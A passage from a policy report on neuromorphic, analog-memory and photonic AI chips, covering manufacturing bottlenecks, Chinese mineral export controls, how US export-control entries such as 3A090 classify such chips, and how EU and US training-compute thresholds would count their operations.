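| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm, planar; GlobalFoundries | Speed of the external memory |
| NorthPole | 12 nm, non-planar | Number of chips needed to hold a large model |
| Peking University's phase-change chip | 40 nm with added phase-change material | Drift, and the circuits around the memory |
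| SPIN silicon-photonics processor | 220 nm silicon layer; commercial photonic line | Lasers and electronics outside the chip |
| Q.ANT's lithium niobate processor | Thin-film lithium niobate; converted line at IMS CHIPS | Small-scale production and separate electronics |
| TSMC's COUPE optical engine | 65 nm photonics under 7 nm-class electronics; TSMC | Stacking capacity, fibre attachment and lasers |

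Of the chips in the table, only Loihi 2 clearly depends on EUV lithography. NorthPole, the chip closest to running a useful language model, does not. This is evidence that a new design can partly make up for old lithography, but much weaker evidence that a country could do without advanced chipmaking.

### Could China avoid the lithography limit?

Some argue that China could use photonics to make powerful AI chips without EUV, because it already has the DUV machines needed to make waveguides. Other countries hope for something similar. *Under the Microscope Inquiry Response*, a British submission on chips, argues that the UK depends on overseas suppliers for electronic chips but not for photonic ones. That sounds too confident. A report described in Electronic Specifier's *Photonics will light up the UK* calls for a taskforce to make the business case for a UK pilot line, a semi-industrial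 facility where a manufacturer proves it can make a chip consistently.

China already has such lines. CHIPX, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University institute in Wuxi, opened one in 2024 and announced its first 6-inch wafer of thin-film lithium niobate chips, made with DUV lithography, in June 2025. CHIPX says the line can make 12,000 wafers a year. This is serious progress for a difficult material, but a year's output at that capacity would have the area of only about 3,000 standard silicon wafers, which one of TSMC's largest sites can process in about a day.

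The newer institutions are further from production. Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems in June 2026. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the laboratory will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power but said that fundamental scientific problems keep the chips from reaching their theoretical performance. Lightelligence, which developed the PACE processor, is one of the laboratory's backers, according to *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

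A second Shanghai laboratory, for neuromorphic photonic computing, opened in September at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. 喻 (2026) reports in *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室* that the laboratory plans optical systems for factories, transport and communications. These applications are useful but don't require large language models. Neither laboratory is evidence that China can make a photonic replacement for data-centre GPUs.

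China's main difficulty would be the electronics. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV lithography, so a Chinese photonic processor could have reasonably modern converters and control logic. But these electronics would compete with Huawei's Ascend chips for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre production. Photonics would therefore help only if it produced more useful computing per wafer than ordinary AI chips do. No developer has yet shown this for a large language model.

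Memory is a harder limit, because a photonic processor would usually still need HBM, and Huawei's pods have relied heavily on foreign HBM. Huawei has since announced memory of its own design for its newer chips, which may reduce this dependence, but that would help ordinary Ascend chips as much as photonic ones.

Digital neuromorphic chips are a more plausible way to avoid lithography limits. A chip like NorthPole needs neither EUV nor HBM, and SMIC could probably make something comparable. But large models would require a huge amount of silicon. A standard wafer holds about 64 such chips, so the 3,700 to 10,500 needed for a trillion-weight model would take roughly 60 to 160 wafers with no defects, or 130 to 360 at the 45% yield in the earlier example. By comparison, the two Rubin GPUs that could hold the same model contain four logic dies in total.

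China could accept this drawback for small models, which need a manageable number of chips. Large models would need so many chips that China would run short of factory capacity instead of advanced machines.

### China's controls on gallium, germanium and indium phosphide

The lasers and special wafers create a dependence on China, which produces about 70% of the world's refined indium. The American company AXT also makes most of its indium phosphide substrates there.

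| Material | Use in photonics | Chinese export rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Gallium arsenide lasers | Licence required; ban on sales to US military users; wider US ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Germanium | Detectors, and the core of optical fibre | Same as for gallium |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers, fast modulators and detectors | Licence required |

China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. In late November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The suspension covers only the second clause of the 2024 notice, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains. The first clause, which bans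 exports to US military users and for military purposes, still applies.

The extension also looks fragile. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres shortly before, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures. The gallium arsenide lasers that Kohli and Teissier favour would reduce the need for indium phosphide but increase dependence on gallium, whose supply China controls even more completely. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

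Indium phosphide falls under a separate February 2025 order, which the suspension doesn't affect. The order also covers trimethylindium, according to IEA's *Decision to implement export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium*. Laser makers use this compound to grow the thin alloy layers, so a firm that buys its substrates in Japan could still depend on a Chinese chemical. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Material Crunch* that the order also covers production technologies.

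Diplomacy has brought some relief. After a summit in May 2026, the White House (2026) said that China would address US concerns about shortages of several minerals, including indium. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements did not mention the rare-earth agreement. China began approving a new batch of indium phosphide exports late that month, but suppliers told Han (2026) that the shortage would probably continue.

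By November, production capacity seemed to limit AXT at least as much as licences did. Its indium phosphide revenue in the third quarter was $54.3 million, more than four times the figure a year earlier, and it was still rationing supplies to all its customers. Licences still affect who gets the wafers, because AXT doesn't need one to sell to laser makers inside China. Its chief executive called that market a compelling opportunity for this reason.

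Licences also make long contracts uncertain. An individual licence lasts at most one year and a general one at most three, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*. The article describes a letter of intent to supply Coherent's European factories from 2027 through 2029, and a five-year deal between another Chinese producer and the US firm Applied Optoelectronics. The five-year deal will outlast any licence the producer can hold today, so the Chinese government will be able to reconsider it partway through.

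China's position also has limits. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production. US companies such as Lumentum and Coherent also make many of the lasers, and Coherent plans to more than double its Texas capacity by the end of 2027, after doubling it this year. But buyers can't switch substrate suppliers quickly, because they have to test a new supplier's wafers at length before using them in products.

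### Which bottlenecks remain

| Type of chip | EUV lithography | HBM | New bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital neuromorphic | Unnecessary at 12 to 22 nm | Avoidable, at the cost of many more wafers | Few |
| Analog memory | Unnecessary for the memory arrays | Avoidable for weights that fit on the chip | Control of new materials, calibration |
| Photonic processor | Unnecessary for the optics, useful for the electronics | Usually still needed for large models | Lasers, fibre attachment, sometimes special wafers |
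| Optical link | Still needed for the GPUs it connects | Still needed | Lasers, fibre attachment |

Analog chips would most change who can make AI hardware if the technology worked at full scale, because a factory with 40-nanometre equipment could then make chips without EUV, and those chips wouldn't need HBM for the weights. So far, the largest analog language models exist only in simulation. Photonic processors attract more attention as a way around US controls, but HBM and modern electronics remain the stronger limits on them. They also need indium phosphide, which gives China a bottleneck it can control.

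## Which export controls apply to the chip

China restricts some of the materials that photonic chips need, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful finished chips. The US limits suit GPUs best, so they can miss an unusual chip that is powerful or cover one that is of little use for large models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a numbered list of goods that may need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and 4A004 lists "neural computers" and "optical computers". An exporter has to check each entry separately, because a chip that isn't covered by one can still fall under another.

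### Neural and optical computers

4A004 has no speed threshold, so whether it covers a chip depends on its definitions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) defines a neural computer as a device designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a group of neurons, distinguished by hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections based on earlier data. It defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose logic elements are "based on directly coupled optical devices". The UK kept this wording after leaving the EU.

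Other countries use similar wording because it comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common control lists. BIS revised the US version of 4A004 after a Wassenaar meeting (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018) and later made only editorial changes to its technical notes (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Hong Kong uses the same entry number and the same two terms (Trade and Industry Department, *Category 4—Computers*, last revised July 2025). An analyst can therefore expect similar controls to apply in many places, although each government has its own licensing policy.

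Intel's Loihi 2 probably counts as a neural computer, or as a component of one, because it imitates neurons and its circuits can change weights as data arrives. An exporter might argue that the chip must also change the number of its connections, since the definition mentions both. Switching learning off would not exempt the chip, because the test is what the hardware can do. SpiNNaker2 is a weaker fit, since it learns through software on ordinary processor cores. IBM's NorthPole can't learn, so it doesn't fit. How well a chip fits the definition has little to do with its computing power. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip with 512 neurons, fits better than NorthPole, which runs language models with billions of weights.

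Hybrid photonic processors are harder to classify. They represent data as light, and in an interferometer mesh the light passes directly from one optical device to the next. But the interferometers only mix beams, while electronics perform what a computer scientist would call logic. The processor also converts the light back into an electrical signal after every multiplication. The better reading is that the definition covers all-optical computers but not hybrid accelerators, though a cautious exporter would ask BIS for a ruling. Optical links clearly fall outside the definition because they do no calculation.

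If a company's machine falls under 4A004, related entries in the European text also control software specially designed to develop or produce it, and the technology needed to develop, produce or use it. A start-up could therefore need a licence to send unpublished design files to a foreign partner. The summary page *Classification Details* lists two exceptions that allow some shipments under the US entry without a licence, but neither extends to China.

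Entry 4A003 covers fast digital computers, but its performance measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. A chip that can't do such arithmetic scores zero, however fast it runs AI models. The limit on Hong Kong's list is now 70 trillion weighted operations per second, up from 29 trillion in the 2020 European text, and a 4-bit accelerator reaches neither.

3A001.i covers electro-optic modulators that are designed for analog signals and operate above 10 gigahertz with low loss and a low drive voltage. A photonic processor may need one because it represents numbers by the brightness of its beams. The entry mainly affects firms that sell modulators separately. Modulators for ordinary optical links carry digital data, so the entry should not cover most of them.

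### How 3A090 measures a chip

3A090 matters far more for large models. It relies on total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of MACs per second, and the 2 converts MACs into operations. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on the same scale. NVIDIA's B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 4,500 at 8 bits and 9,000 at 4 bits, and its TPP is 36,000 in all three cases.

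BIS uses the highest TPP that a chip reaches at any bit length, takes the manufacturer's best advertised speed as correct, and ignores any gain from sparsity. The bit length is that of the longest number entering the multiplication, so the precision of the result doesn't matter. If the chip multiplies 4-bit inputs by 4-bit weights, the bit length is 4, however noisy the output. This rule settles much of the uncertainty about what bit length to assign to a beam of light.

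Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors. BIS added the measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
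|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The October 2023 limits still apply, as listed in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). BIS repeated them unchanged in February 2025. Its latest major rule, from November 2026, changed who needs a licence and what chip factories must check, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports no change to the limits.

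The TPP limits below 4,800 apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. A chip for robots or cameras is controlled under these rules only if its TPP reaches 4,800, and even then a licence exception may be available.

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. It doesn't cover HBM in the same package as a processor if processing is the package's main function. A Chinese developer whose photonic processor falls outside the speed limits could therefore still need a US licence to buy HBM for it.

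### Five chips classified

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | Not needed | Controlled |
| Neurophos T100 (projected) | 470,000 | 4 | 1,880,000 | Not needed | Controlled if the optical core counts |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 | Not needed | Not controlled |
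| IBM NorthPole | about 400 | 4 | about 1,600 | 2.0 | Not controlled |
| Intel Loihi 2 | about 17 | 8 | about 140 | Not needed | Not controlled |

The T100's TPP would be almost 400 times the main limit and equal to that of 52 B200s. This greatly exaggerates the chip's usefulness, since it would be slower than one B200 at 16 bits. The TPP also depends on Neurophos's marketing, and it doubled when the company raised its performance claim from 235 to 470 petaOPS.

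Lightmatter's result depends on how the company counted operations. If it counted each MAC as one operation, the TPP doubles to 2,096, which is above the 1,600 limit, and whether the chip is controlled then depends on its performance density. 3A090.b.2 would apply if the non-planar logic dies covered less than about 655 square millimetres, and the stricter 3A090.a.2 if they covered less than about 354. The earlier estimate of about 670 square millimetres, based on Loihi 2's transistor density, would put the chip just outside both controls, so an exporter would need the actual dimensions.

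IBM's figure of 115 petaops for a 288-card system puts NorthPole almost exactly at the lowest TPP limit. Even if the chip is slightly faster than this figure implies, its 800-square-millimetre die keeps its density well below 3.2. A version 50% faster would have a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3, so 3A090.b.1 would apply. A redesign with NorthPole's current speed on a 270-square-millimetre die would come under 3A090.a.

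BIS applies these limits to each chip separately. The 84 cards that run IBM's 8-billion-weight model have a combined TPP of about 134,000, nearly four times that of a B200, but none of them is controlled. The rule allows this because low-density chips need much more silicon and electricity to do the same work. This reasoning is reasonable for training but weaker for running models, which NorthPole does well.

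Loihi 2's figure comes from Intel's claim that Hala Point's 1,152 chips together perform up to 20 petaops. Intel also says the whole machine performs 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 5 per chip if each operation counts as one MAC. Both figures are far below the limit, but the larger one is safer to use because BIS uses the highest advertised speed.

### Does an analog core count?

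3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the limits. Neurophos could argue that an optical core is not a digital unit, so its 470 petaOPS should not count toward those limits. The same argument would apply to resistive-memory crossbars.

The rest of the entry weakens that argument. The notes list neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips covered, without limiting them to digital designs. The definition of TPP counts all the processing units on the chip, not only the digital ones. On this reading, a chip needs one digital unit to qualify, and its analog units then count toward TPP too. Almost any accelerator for large models would qualify, because it needs digital circuits for control and nonlinear functions.

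Neither reading is certain. Chips named in a note must still fit the entry's opening words, and many neural and in-memory processors are fully digital. The T100 may be controlled even on the narrow reading. Its projected speed of 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 6,400. The steep fall in speed between 4 and 16 bits suggests that ordinary digital circuits do the 16-bit work. If so, those circuits exceed the limit without the optical core.

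The technical note to 4A090 includes digital, hybrid and analog computers, so a maker can't argue that an analog machine isn't a computer. But the entry covers a computer only if it contains a chip that meets or exceeds the 3A090 limits.

3A090 has no way to calculate MacTOPS for a chip that performs no multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). Unconventional AI's planned oscillators, for example, would influence one another's timing instead. An inspector could estimate how many MACs a digital simulation would need, but the entry contains no instruction for exporters to do that.

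### Planar dies and the density limits

The density formula leaves out the area of dies with planar transistors, which can work against a hybrid chip or in its favour. A photonic processor with a TPP of 2,000, a 300-square-millimetre non-planar electronic die and a 700-square-millimetre planar photonic die would have a density of 2,000/300, or 6.7, and so would fall under 3A090.a.2. If the photonic die counted as well, the density would be 2.0 and the chip would fall outside that control.

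If every die is planar, the area in the formula is zero and the density is undefined. The natural reading is that the density limits then don't apply, leaving only the TPP limit of 4,800. A 40-nanometre analog memory chip could then have a TPP of 4,799 however small it was, and a buyer could fill a server with them. BIS presumably left out planar dies because old processes couldn't produce competitive digital AI chips. Analog memory could make chips from those processes competitive, although nobody has yet built one that runs a large language model well.

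### What the foundry has to check

A foundry often can't tell what a customer's chip will do. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and companies that package chips must presume that a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres.

One way out is for an approved or authorised designer to state the chip's TPP and density. Another is for the foundry, or an approved packaging company, to confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, the limit is 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry can estimate the number by multiplying the die area by the process's transistor density, or get a more exact count from the design file.

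The transistor test doesn't require counting operations, so it suits spiking chips as well as GPUs. Loihi 2 has 2.3 billion transistors and NorthPole about 22 billion, so both could pass. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion. If its electronics use an advanced process, the foundry would have to presume that the processor is controlled, even though its TPP is probably too low. If BIS recognised the designer, the designer could rebut this presumption with its own figures. The test ignores optical components and memory cells, and it doesn't apply to a 40-nanometre planar chip.

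Many designers can currently count as authorised without applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has moved the end of this arrangement from 13 April to 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer must have applied for approval to count as authorised, and that status ends 180 days after the application.

The November 2026 rule is stricter for designers in China, in many other countries that already needed licences, and in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries can no longer clear these designers' chips by counting transistors. The photonics company Lightelligence, which Dumé places in Singapore, could need BIS approval before a foundry made it an advanced electronic die. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers can't become authorised either, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved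 them. Start-ups with unusual chips may find this harder than large firms, because they have fewer lawyers and no record with the agency.

### Which chips can go to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presumes that it will refuse a licence to send 3A090 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception in January. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. HBM and ordinary external memory are both types of DRAM. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, but the B200's TPP is too high.

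The T100 would exceed both limits, with a TPP about 90 times the threshold and a memory bandwidth of 20,000 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit suits GPUs but would not restrict a chip that kept all its weights in resistive memory or in the fast on-chip memory that NorthPole uses, because neither is DRAM.

The other conditions could block exports of a new chip even if its speed was acceptable. The exporter must show that the product is already on sale in the United States, that exports won't delay American orders, and that production won't take factory capacity away from American buyers. The total TPP shipped to China can't exceed half the total shipped to US customers. A start-up that has sold 100 chips in the United States could ship at most 50 to China, and one with no US sales could ship none.

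An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of any memory in the package. For an analog chip, the laboratory would have to decide what counts as a processing unit before it could measure anything.

### Chinese companies and data centres abroad

The controls apply to a Chinese company even when it takes delivery in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group lists countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The licence requirement dates from November 2023. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they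 already held, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

The controls had a larger gap for computing power rented remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from those countries.

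That is roughly the peak performance of 750 NVIDIA H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exceeding it would take only seven T100s, compared with 334 B200s, though the seven T100s would be far less useful for training or for generating answers. A data centre that used only NorthPole cards would contain no chips covered by the rule, even if it had more than 7,500 cards. That many cards could hold a trillion-weight model if IBM's more efficient layouts worked at that size.

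The limit also applies across data centres whose networks let them work as one pool, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a cluster over several buildings joined by optical links. A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if chips already installed there are later used to provide this much computing power to Chinese companies. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the company files a report.

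These rules do not directly apply to a chip that a Chinese firm designs and makes without relevant US technology. But BIS claims authority over many chips made abroad under its foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept the worldwide version of that authority. Whether a new chip is designed or made with US technology can therefore matter as much as its TPP.

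### How the rules treat links between chips

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed on AI arithmetic but had slower links. BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, so an exporter can no longer avoid 3A090 by slowing a chip's connections. The drawback is that 3A090 no longer accounts for performance gained by linking many chips, as Huawei does in its pods.

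Interconnect bandwidth returned to the export controls in January 2026 as a figure applicants must report, with no limit set on it. BIS defines it as the total rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. With co-packaged optics, if the optical engine is a separate chip in the package, traffic between it and the processor doesn't count. Optical traffic leaving the package should count if BIS treats the whole package as the product, but the definition doesn't make this clear.

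A second difficulty is that traffic to distant DRAM doesn't count towards the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second if it travels over a link that already counts towards interconnect bandwidth. A chip could read its own HBM at 6,400 gigabytes per second and distant memory at another 1,800, the rate at which a Rubin GPU can exchange data with its pod. It would stay within the limit while reading 8,200 in total. The gap matters little today because distant memory is a poor substitute for HBM, but better optical links would widen it.

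A separate control in 4A003 covers equipment specially designed to combine digital computers over external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. A single modern optical lane carries 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second, so the speed test excludes almost nothing. Whether equipment is controlled therefore depends on the exemptions for passive equipment, internal connections and network controllers. Plain fibre is exempt because it is passive. Google's mirror-based switches are harder to classify, because they don't process the data but have moving parts that an operator controls.

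### China's draft technology controls

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

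The entries on clusters are probably the most relevant to new hardware, since China's lead in very large optical pods depends on knowing how to make thousands of chips work together. The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. What Peking University published in *Science* about its phase-change chip should therefore be exempt, but an unpublished manufacturing recipe would not be.

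### Would a technology-neutral rule work better?

Kashif and colleagues' concern about counting operations matters more for export controls than for rules on training, because a server full of NorthPole cards can run a useful language model without containing any 3A090 chips. One response would be to define controlled chips by what they can do, regardless of the physical process they use.

The simplest change would be to remove the word "digital" from 3A090 and count MACs performed by any means. That would settle the status of the T100's optical core and of analog memory. The new rule would need careful limits, because passive objects also perform MACs. The white paint mentioned earlier acts as a million-by-million matrix, so with 1,000 sets of 8-bit inputs per second it would have a TPP of 16,000, more than three times the main limit. Restricting the rule to integrated circuits with programmable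 weights would exclude the paint, but it would also exclude metasurfaces that hold a trained model permanently.

A test of useful work would avoid such absurd results. A laboratory could measure how many tokens per second a chip produces with a standard language model at a set level of accuracy. The same test would work for a GPU and a photonic processor, and it would identify chips that perform poorly in practice despite a high peak speed. But the result would depend on software. An exporter could supply poor software for the test, and the buyer could improve it after delivery. BIS would also have to replace the standard model regularly, and a designer couldn't be sure of a chip's legal status until the finished chip was tested. TPP is a crude measure, but an engineer can calculate it from a datasheet before anyone makes the chip.

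When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on its 2022 rules, one commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them (BIS, 2023). Another warned that misunderstandings would lead to violations and that simpler controls work better. BIS rejected the first criticism but simplified 3A090 anyway. A separate test for every kind of unusual chip would undo some of that simplification in order to control products that mostly don't exist yet.

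4A004 has no numerical limit. It defines a machine by its resemblance to a brain or its use of light, so it can cover a tiny research chip while leaving out NorthPole. A broad definition without a measure of performance would probably have the same problem.

A narrower amendment looks more sensible for now. BIS could state that analog and optical processing units count towards TPP, and explain how to calculate density when every die is planar. Both changes would fit into the existing notes and wouldn't affect ordinary GPUs. They wouldn't cover NorthPole, whose performance really is below the limits, or oscillators that perform no MACs. In the meantime, the November rule lets BIS require a licence for individual products by notifying a company that they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre. That power covers only items already within the advanced-chip controls, so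 BIS couldn't use it for a chip entirely outside 3A090.

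## Whether its use can be counted, audited and verified

Export controls are based on measurements of the chip, whereas several newer laws are based on the number of operations used to train a model. If that number exceeds a set level, called a training-compute threshold, the developer has extra legal duties. These thresholds apply to any hardware, but their wording fits digital chips best, and it isn't obvious how a developer should count an optical multiplication or a spike.

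### The wording of the thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lower threshold, 10²⁵, which applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. (A floating-point number has a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.) The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue against the classification, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

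California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a broader phrase, "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The governor signed the narrower version in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

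Only the EU has detailed guidance on counting. The European Commission (2025) lets developers choose between two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each, and U is the share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples took 370,000 hours on NVIDIA H100s, or about 6.5 × 10²³ operations at half the peak speed. The architecture-based method calculates operations from the model's design, and for most language models it counts six per weight per token. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

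### Counting an optical MAC

It is unclear whether the law should count the MACs that a photonic processor performs with light. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The brightness of a beam is not a floating-point number, but a hybrid processor takes its inputs from digital memory and returns its results there, so its optical MACs arguably "involve" floating-point numbers.

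The American wording leaves less room for counting analog operations, because an analog MAC is strictly neither an integer nor a floating-point operation. New York's earlier phrase would have covered it. A regulator would probably reject the strict reading, which would exempt a model of any size trained on photonic chips, but neither state's definition settles whether analog operations count.

In practice, the architecture-based method avoids most of the difficulty, because a model with a given number of weights and training tokens gets the same count whether its developer trained it on GPUs, in resistive memory or with interferometers. A developer who uses an unusual training method, such as direct feedback alignment, can't apply the rule of six directly but can still count its multiplications.

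The European Commission's guidance counts all operations equally regardless of numerical precision, whereas US export controls weight them by bit length. If Neurophos's planned T100 chip could train models at its projected 4-bit speed, 100 of them running at 30% of their peak would pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold in about eight days. At the chip's projected 16-bit speed, they would need 26 years. A 4-bit operation would probably contribute much less to training than a 16-bit one, but both would count equally toward the threshold.

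### Counting a spike

When a spike arrives at a digital chip, the chip usually adds a whole-number weight to a running total. California and New York would count this because it is an integer operation. The EU's position is less certain because its threshold mentions only floating-point operations. However, the Act describes floating-point numbers as a subset of the real numbers, and whole numbers fit that description. The Commission also tells developers to include, as a general rule, all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. A developer who left out spikes because they involve integer operations would be taking a considerable legal risk.

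Deciding how many operations to count is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer trains a spiking model with 200 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens. The neurons run for four time steps per token, and 5% of their inputs fire at each step. If the operations in the rest of training grow in proportion to those in the forward pass, the developer could defend three very different totals.

| What the developer counts | Operations per weight per token, forward pass | Whole training run |
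|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network of the same size | 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Every connection at every time step | 8 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the additions that spikes trigger | 0.2 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

The total in the third row is below the EU threshold, and the other two are above it. The sensible choice is to count the operations the training hardware performs. A GPU simulating the network normally processes every connection at every step, including the silent ones, so the second row is right for most spiking models today. The third row would be right only for a chip that skips silent inputs throughout training.

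The hardware-based method also has a gap when a chip system has more than one speed figure. Intel gives two for Hala Point, 20 petaops and 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. The first is 26 times the second even if each synaptic operation counts as a multiply-accumulate, which is two operations. A 30% error margin means little unless the Commission says which figure to use.

None of this matters much yet. Even running continuously at 20 petaops, Hala Point would need 16 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Regulators have time to write a counting rule before any neuromorphic or photonic machine could train a model that needs one.

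### What belongs to the training run

When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission also counts the operations that produced those weights. Converting Qwen into the first SpikingBrain model took about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, which its developers put at less than 2% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. The total under EU rules would therefore be at least 50 times as high, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

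Distillation is a partial exception, since the Commission leaves out the computing that trained the parent model. But it does count the computing used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away. So a chip that can only run models can still add to a training total. If NorthPole cards ran an 8-billion-weight model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, they would perform 1.6 × 10²² operations, all of which would raise the question of whether the EU counts integer arithmetic.

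Learning after release mostly falls outside the thresholds. The EU counts activities before deployment, and the American laws count changes that "the developer applies". Such learning also uses little computation per device. A device that trained a 3-billion-weight model on a million tokens a day would perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, and would take 1.5 million years to reach 10²⁵. But a million such devices with pooled updates would reach that total in about 18 months, and a developer who combined the updates into a new model would probably have to count the computation behind them.

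The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold in response to "increased hardware efficiency". A more efficient chip lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models were about to cross it and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. Conventional chips alone are already bringing many models to the threshold.

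### Do neuromorphic chips defeat audits?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic hardware undermines three regulatory tools: compute thresholds, because spikes aren't floating-point operations; inspection of weights, because the weights keep changing; and dataset records, because the chip learns from whatever its sensors pick up. The paper's main evidence is NorthPole, for which it estimates a hundredfold reduction in operations from "synaptic events". NorthPole doesn't use spikes, so that estimate has no clear basis.

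The argument is much stronger for some systems than for others, and what matters is where the learning happens.

| What an auditor checks | Trained on GPUs, then frozen on the chip | Still learning on the chip |
|---|---|---|
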